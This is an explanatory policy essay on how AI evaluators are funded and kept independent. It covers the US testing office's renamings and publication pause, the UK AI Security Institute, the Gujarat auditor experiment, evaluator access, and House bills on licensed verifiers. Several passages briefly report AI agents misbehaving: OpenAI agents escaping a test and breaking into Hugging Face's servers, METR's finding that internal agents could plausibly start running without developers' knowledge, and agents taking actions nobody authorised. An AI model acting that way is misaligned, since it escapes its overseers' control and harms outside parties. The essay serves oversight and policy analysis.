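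President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety soon after he returned to office in January 2025 but left the institute in place. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure within weeks. In February the press reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those still on probation. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described the institute as "effectively done for".

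The AI Safety Institute survived, although some staff left. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing, renamed the institute in June 2025 instead of closing it. Days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a draft name that kept the word "safety", but Lutnick's final choice, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropped it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Lutnick's promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

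NIST (2025) described the renamed office, CAISI, as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. That role is awkward for an evaluator because it requires good relations with companies, which testing can sometimes damage. But CAISI continued testing, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force on new terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

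Up to this point the administration had mainly changed the office's priorities, which a new government is entitled to do.

### A director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but dropped him four days later. The department told Mitchell only that it had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities to join. It appointed Chris Fall instead, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

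Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the Defense Secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Burns was probably removed because he came from Anthropic in particular, not because he came from an AI developer. The accounts of his removal focus on Anthropic and not on OpenAI. It is reasonable to object to putting someone straight from a leading developer in charge of testing that developer and its competitors. But an administration worried about this could have kept Burns away from decisions about his former employers, or ruled out recent employees of every AI company. No official seems to have proposed either.

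Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official said his appointment was "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier, also became CAISI's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

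### The June order and the halt to publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days.

The order gave much of the new testing work to other agencies. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, summarised these provisions in a letter to two White House officials. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to run a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. They would also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments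 with developers and researchers.

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would still test models and share its findings inside the government.

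The security concern is serious. An attacker can use a public test result to choose a model and estimate how far it will get, and a detailed method can help the attacker even more. The NSA also knows things about real attacks that a small civilian office does not. Even an evaluator well insulated from political pressure would need to keep some results secret.

But this concern doesn't fit very well with what CAISI published afterwards. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

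Z.ai had already let anyone download GLM-5.2, and Moonshot was about to do the same with Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) noted in its GLM-5.2 assessment that people who run such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards. These two reports would probably be more useful to an attacker than one about an American model whose developer can refuse to serve him.

The choice of what to publish makes more sense as competition with China. Publishing reports on Chinese models discourages businesses from using them, while not reporting on American models hides their weaknesses from rivals. Officials may sincerely regard that as national security too. But it also leaves the customers of American companies without public warnings from US government testers.

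The effect of the June instruction is less clear. On NIST's list of the office's announcements, the model assessments from the year before the pause were also of Chinese models, and the joint pre-release tests with UK AISI date from the Biden years. CAISI therefore seems to have largely stopped publishing full assessments of American models before any known order to do so. It might have expected such an order and complied early, the companies' agreements might have restricted publication, or a small staff might have had other priorities.

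The office still publishes its methods and, when the model is Chinese, its results, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says it has stopped publishing its research. In October it co-issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take. The tenth is to share information publicly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the office's draft guidance, released on 24 November, on measuring how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

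Even CAISI's assessments of Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that CAISI had dropped findings about propaganda and censorship from them. The administration's own AI plan had told CAISI to study these subjects and publish the results "as appropriate". The omission could reflect a wish for calmer relations with Beijing or a decision to concentrate on cyber-attacks.

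Members of both parties complained. Budd supported the order's security aims but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open results help other researchers. In August a group of Democratic senators asked how the government was assessing advanced models and deciding whether to limit access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026). By November CAISI had not resumed publishing assessments of American models.

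### Tests that officials could ignore

Another weakness is that CAISI's evaluations can have little influence on decisions, as Transformer concludes happened in the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. CAISI seems to have tested the restricted model only days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical abilities. But the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks.

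Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that when Amazon had safety concerns about Anthropic, it contacted Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Other officials believed the June order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Rivalry between departments may therefore explain CAISI's decline as well as a plan to silence it would. Insulation would not have helped much, because officials don't need to corrupt an evaluator whose results carry no legal weight. They can ignore it, however independent it is.

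### Closer to the White House

The office changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, and this order probably prompted the change.

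NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks among the office's duties, which leaves classified work to others. CAISSI must also guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American "dominance" of international standards. An office that promotes American systems abroad has a reason to play down their failures at home, even without pressure from the White House.

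On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the office about six months earlier. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the office's leaders closer to the people making AI decisions.

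The Associated Press then reported on 8 November that, according to two former officials speaking anonymously, CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that CAISSI's findings might now be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

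The argument for moving CAISI closer to the President has some merit. Its distance from the President did not help it in June, when others made the decision about Anthropic with little regard for its tests. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, has benefited from good connections, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

This particular arrangement is a problem because Cairncross helped to order the pause in publication, and because an informal reporting line leaves few documents for a court or a congressional committee to examine later. No public account so far describes a changed test result, which is what critics fear most. The extra money had not arrived by November.

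### Why the budget figures disagree

The Associated Press gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and says UK AISI has almost six times as much.

Both sources are right about the American money. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the office also got a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' computer systems. The loan is spread over two years, so it adds $5 million in 2026, for a total of $15 million. The sources also roughly agree about the British budget, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million.

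The $10 million, less than 2% of what CPB received in its last year, is the better guide to what the office can count on, since the loan covers only two years. Bills in Congress would raise that amount and give the office a basis in law, but none had passed when Fall left.

### The British office

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded UK AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it has no statute of its own and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It has more than three times CAISI's staff.

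Ministers have also changed the British institute's direction. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit at which Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would no longer focus on bias or on disinformation spread by AI. The government changed these priorities openly, but it did so with a single announcement and no vote in Parliament.

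Since then the institute has kept publishing results that companies and governments might have preferred to keep quiet, such as those from Zero Energy, and has disclosed incidents in its own tests that reflected badly on it. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the public cannot give it credit for those.

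UK AISI also makes grants, so it already does part of what an evaluation fund would do. In 2024 it launched a grant programme on AI's wider risks to society. In July 2025 it started the Alignment Project, with an initial £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems safe and under human control. The project's backers include charities, research councils, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic.

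Anthropic therefore helps fund research grants from the body that tests its models. There is no evidence that the company has been tested more leniently as a result, but a public fund would be meant to avoid such ties. There is also no sign that ministers have steered the grants, though they have had little reason to, because most of the money goes to research rather than to independent testers.

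| | US office (now CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Statute of its own | No | No |
| Power to compel companies | No | No |
| Yearly budget | $10m, or about $15m with the loan | Roughly $80m to $90m |
| Renamed | 2025 and 2026 | 2025 |
| Results on American models since June 2026 | Only as comparisons in reports on Chinese models | Published, including those for GPT-6 Astra |

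### Better design or a friendlier government?

UK AISI and CAISI are so similar in law that legal design can explain little of the difference between them. A minister could tell UK AISI to stop publishing, as officials told CAISI in June, and no statute would prevent it.

Some features of British government may still help protect the institute. A 2010 law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, and ministers do not normally dismiss them, so it would be harder to remove a director after four days because of a former employer. The institute's larger budget also helps because it pays for tests that developers find useful, which gives them a reason to keep cooperating and other departments a reason to listen. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, works with the institute. But that budget depends on the goodwill of ministers, who could cut it.

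British ministers also have less to lose from a bad test result, because most of the leading models belong to American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American. A report that an OpenAI model can break into a company network doesn't embarrass a leading British company, and it makes the institute look competent. In Washington, the same report might affect a company that the President favours or is fighting, or the country's race with China.

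The British institute came closest to a political test in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservatives. It survived, and Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, became its chief executive under Labour. That is a good sign, but Labour had never opposed the institute. A much stronger test would be an incoming government that saw it as an enemy's creation, as some of Trump's officials saw the American one.

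A friendlier government therefore seems the better explanation, though two offices with three years of history are not enough to prove it. UK AISI is weak evidence that an evaluator can safely sit inside a ministry, because ministers have not yet wanted to silence it.

### Control without closure

The evidence of political capture in the American office is strongest for appointments. If the reports about Burns are accurate, the White House removed him as head of the office largely because of a quarrel with one of the companies he would have evaluated. The evidence about findings is more mixed, because officials limited what the public could see but gave a security reason that was at least partly genuine. Both actions were probably lawful, since CAISI belongs to the executive branch and its director had no protection from dismissal even before *Trump v. Slaughter*.

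Political intervention at CAISI took little effort compared with CPB. CPB's directors held off their dismissals for months, while Burns was gone in four days. Trump published his order to CPB about NPR, but the public learned of the instruction to CAISI from a newspaper citing unnamed sources. CAISI had no board to object and no obvious way to sue.

An administration that can steer an office this easily has little reason to abolish it. CAISSI costs very little by federal standards, produces useful comparisons with Chinese models and gives companies somewhere to take their questions. Shortly before the pause, OpenAI was asking the government to strengthen it. CPB cost half a billion dollars a year and would not do what the President wanted, so closing it let him save money and retaliate. The comparison is weak evidence that insulation makes termination more likely, which would contradict Lewis's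 statistics on American agencies. CAISSI is only three years old and has not yet reached the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found the risk of closure highest.

A private corporation with its own board could have kept Burns and published its assessments in June, or at least forced officials to put their objections in writing. Secrecy would have been harder to resist, because the government could have used the same security grounds to restrict any results that relied on classified information. The administration could also still have given the most important testing to the NSA, as Trump's order did, leaving the corporation to publish what it could learn without the government's help.

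## Who pays the evaluator: experiments and the private alternative

A public fund would expose evaluators to political pressure, a risk worth accepting only if private money carries a comparable one. The best evidence that it does comes from an experiment in India, where economists changed who paid pollution auditors and measured the effects.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at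 a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories in a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
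2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

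The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had readings repeated at a sample of those factories too, so they could check auditors' honesty under both systems.

| | Factory hires and pays | Random auditor, central pay, checks |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often auditors reported compliance than the repeat readings did, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
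| Auditors' particulate readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The first row gives the main result, that the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The other rows, on soot and dust from boilers, show that auditors had been cheating by writing down figures between 75% and 100% of the limit, which made a factory look legal without attracting attention. Factory-paid auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings as over the limit, but 59% of the repeat measurements were over it. The new system did not end the cheating, as the 39% shows.

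Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at factories in the new system than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not come merely from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few factories outside the new system had extremely high readings, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped, so the result on pollution is less secure than the one on false reports.

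The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other, because a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no repeat checks, and an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The evidence supports using all four parts together, and a central pool of money might achieve much less by itself.

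### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's monitoring team judged collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans, more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side.

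An older change in the industry allows a cleaner comparison. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in 2012 that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did between those years, and that the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged borrowers. Although this was not an experiment, a lasting difference in the agencies' methods would not explain why the gap closed at that point.

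One common explanation for why credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. Published AI test results are just as easy to share, which gives evaluators the same incentive to charge the developer.

### Where AI evaluators get their money

Some evaluators refuse developers' money. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, is funded mainly by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down gifts from employees of the leading developers. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal that it was then open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. METR still accepts free model access from the companies. It also receives some public money through a grant from UK AISI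 and a small contract with the European AI Office.

Philanthropists are a less obvious source of conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest donors to AI safety work and an early funder of Apollo Research, a British evaluator. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main benefactor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, was also an early investor in Anthropic. There is no public sign that either man has asked for gentler results. Both give because they worry about AI, so an evaluator who wanted to please them might be tempted to exaggerate a danger instead.

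Miles Brundage's new institute, AVERI, which promotes AI auditing but performs no audits, has a wider mix of donors. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that it had raised $7.5 million from backers including Coefficient Giving, current and former employees of leading developers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. An insurer is a promising payer because it loses money when an audit misses a problem. But it has little reason to pay for tests of harms that its policies exclude, which may include the worst catastrophes.

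The closest private counterpart to a public fund is the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. The money was mainly for new ways of evaluating models, and an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, was to administer it. As in the Gujarat experiment, pooling the money keeps each developer from directly paying its own evaluator. But the contributions are voluntary, and the companies share an interest in research that embarrasses none of them. The initial sum was about 2% of CPB's last annual appropriation.

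Developers also commission tests themselves. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the organisations that tested its o3 model before release. METR takes no fee, while Pattern Labs is a commercial security firm. A firm that hopes for repeat business has the same incentive to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors, though nobody seems to have measured whether paid AI evaluators are more lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and call the search for other payment models urgent.

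### Dependence on access

An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer if the developer can withdraw access. METR has been unusually open about this dependence. In early 2026 it examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove confidential details and could leave the exercise silently before approving the release of their information.

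METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that these terms and some smaller decisions partly reflected the need for good relations with the companies. METR challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Dropping a weak claim is often good practice, but evaluators are likely to judge a claim more harshly when they could lose access by publishing it. This resembles anticipatory compliance, except that the evaluator is accommodating a company rather than a politician.

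The terms used to be worse. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found.

An evaluator's access can also depend on a company's staff, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It brought in METR to investigate. Two congressional offices describe limits that OpenAI set on the investigation, but their accounts differ. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week of the operation. The Office of Representative Casar describes six days of supervised access to material covering 26 June to 13 July.

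News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR.

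The researchers disagree. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email through access that it had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. Balesni believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

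OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even on OpenAI's account, the company decides what its staff may tell an evaluator and punishes those it thinks have gone too far. A company has to protect confidential information, and an employee who leaks it may deserve dismissal, but other employees may now say less to evaluators to be safe. METR had taken no money from OpenAI, so public funding would not have changed this.

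OpenAI kept working with METR. On 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside groups that would examine its safety work from inside the company. Their access was narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of the four. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

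These terms include some protection. Transluce can publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refuses, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's similar right to explain publicly what limited its work. But Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

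Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. A public fund that paid for Transluce's computing would not have lifted the other restrictions, but one that supported most evaluators could refuse to pay for work on poor terms. A developer could then not simply pick the evaluator that demanded least, though it could still refuse them all.

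### Do evaluations give companies cover?

Some campaigners who want to ban superintelligent AI think that evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a dangerous result rarely obliges a company to do anything, while the company gets free testing and can advertise its cooperation with respected outsiders. They also object that evaluation shifts the burden of proof, because the company may carry on until somebody else demonstrates a danger, when it should have to show that its work is safe. On this view, a public fund would make matters worse because the government's backing would make the evaluations more reassuring.

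Defenders reply that AI laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that stricter laws would need people who already know how to test models. Removing evaluators would not shift the burden of proof to companies, because only a law can do that. UK AISI also says that its tests do not certify any system as safe. Some results have increased pressure on developers. According to NPR, METR's November report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research prompted calls for new regulation.

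The Gujarat experiment supports both sides. Under the old system, audits did give polluters cover, because they put a certified auditor's name on false figures. Once auditors reported more honestly, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution, but they had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. An honest AI evaluation with no penalty behind it might change much less, and the objection is most persuasive where a company can publicise a test and ignore its result.

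### From factories to AI models

The Gujarat result is good evidence that experts report differently when the organisation they are judging no longer chooses and pays them. It also suggests that certificates and rotation rules are not enough to prevent false reporting. But the 80% figure does not apply to AI evaluation. Many of Gujarat's auditors were selling cheap paperwork to small factories, whereas METR and Apollo Research publish their methods and depend on their reputations, so they probably have less false reporting to eliminate.

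A pollutant also has a legal limit, and a second laboratory can sample the same chimney. Evaluators have no agreed limit for most dangerous AI abilities, and two competent teams may get different results from the same model. However, a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for later testing, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. Repeating a random share of evaluations would therefore be practical if developers allowed it, and a fund could pay for the repeats as well as the original tests.

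Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. AI has a handful of leading developers and few evaluators able to test them, so the same evaluators would repeatedly be assigned to the same developers and would still have reason to stay on good terms with them. The factories were also legally required to submit audits and risked closure if they didn't. Proposals to assign AI auditors centrally would need a similar requirement, since a developer that disliked its auditor could otherwise withdraw.

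The experiment also provides little evidence about political capture. The researchers raised the money for the central pool and assigned the auditors themselves, and the scheme lasted only two years. No minister controlled the next year's budget or had reason to protect a particular factory. No comparable experiment has varied political control of auditors' pay, so the size of its effect is unknown.

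## Proposals for publicly backed AI evaluation

Several plans would give the United States better-funded or more independent AI evaluation, and those furthest along are bills in the House of Representatives. No prominent plan seems to be modelled on CPB. The closest in legal form is a proposed nonprofit that would raise private money for NIST, the agency that houses the government's AI testing office. Most of the others would put a Commerce Department official in charge, license private auditors, or both.

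### Paying, licensing and approving

A public body can buy what evaluators need, decide who may act as an evaluator, or decide which models a company may release. These activities require very different amounts of legal power.

A fund can pay for a library of tests if it has money and can sign contracts. Evaluators can ignore the library, and developers can legally refuse to run the tests. Licensing requires a law that makes developers use licensed auditors, rules for granting and withdrawing licences, and a way to challenge a refusal, which could put an evaluator out of business. A body that approves models must be able to stop a company from selling or using its own product. That power normally calls for written reasons, hearings, court review and large fines.

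A body with more power to compel can do more damage if politicians capture it. A captured fund could stop paying a critical evaluator, but a charity could still support that evaluator. A captured licensing office could bar the same evaluator from all legally required work, even if others were willing to pay for it. A captured approval office could take a company's main product off the market. A fund for shared tools is therefore a less tempting target, and recent court rulings suggest that Congress could more easily place it outside the President's control. But it would achieve less by itself, because it could not make a developer grant access to a model.

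### A legal basis for the testing office

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would establish the Commerce Department's testing office, then called CAISI, in law. As introduced, the bill would keep the office inside NIST and let the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the director would have no regulatory power. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, although the arrangement would expire five years after enactment.

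This would make the office harder to abolish for a few years, but hardly more independent. The director "may" publish evaluations but need not, so officials could repeat the June 2026 pause in publication without breaking the law. The office would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. Developers would probably share less without these protections, but the consent rule would let them keep some of the evidence behind an unfavourable report out of public view.

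The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members disagreed mainly about money. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the office would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. The committee's chairman supported a higher budget but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

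*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for the use of a model, and that OpenAI paid for them. An annual budget of $20 million would pay for the tokens for 50 such inquiries, with nothing left for staff.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much broader discussion draft earlier in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would again appoint the office's director, but its budget would be $300 million over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Large developers would also have to hire private verifiers, licensed by the office, to check their safety practices twice a year and send the office the results, according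 to Roll Call. The draft would also fund some shared tools by requiring the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to make grants to developers of critical open-source software.

Most of the opposition concerned other parts of the draft. One advocacy group called its proposed three-year override of state laws on AI model development "a generational mistake", and Democrats also criticised the provision. Some Republicans said that regulation could undermine innovation. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

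### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which kept the private verifiers but did not mention CAISI. It would work as follows:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses the verifiers, who must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry.
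2. Each of the largest developers retains a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. This applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
3. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model.

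The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It also lists penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the verification rules. The bill's main advantage over a fund is that it guarantees access.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it would use the expertise and capacity of private specialists, and the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, likes that competing verifiers could improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate.

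Competition among verifiers has drawbacks as well as benefits, though, if developers choose and pay their own, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without "truly independent verification" and records made as events happen.

The bill contains some safeguards. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as the Gujarat researchers repeated readings, but the bill would not require a minimum number of these checks. The head of the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent the verifiers were. However, licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.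 Small evaluators might refuse the work without this immunity, but it would remove one reason to be careful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Political capture is also a danger because one official, the Under Secretary, would control the licences. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have already attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. An Under Secretary who agreed with these critics could make it hard for those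 evaluators to get licences.

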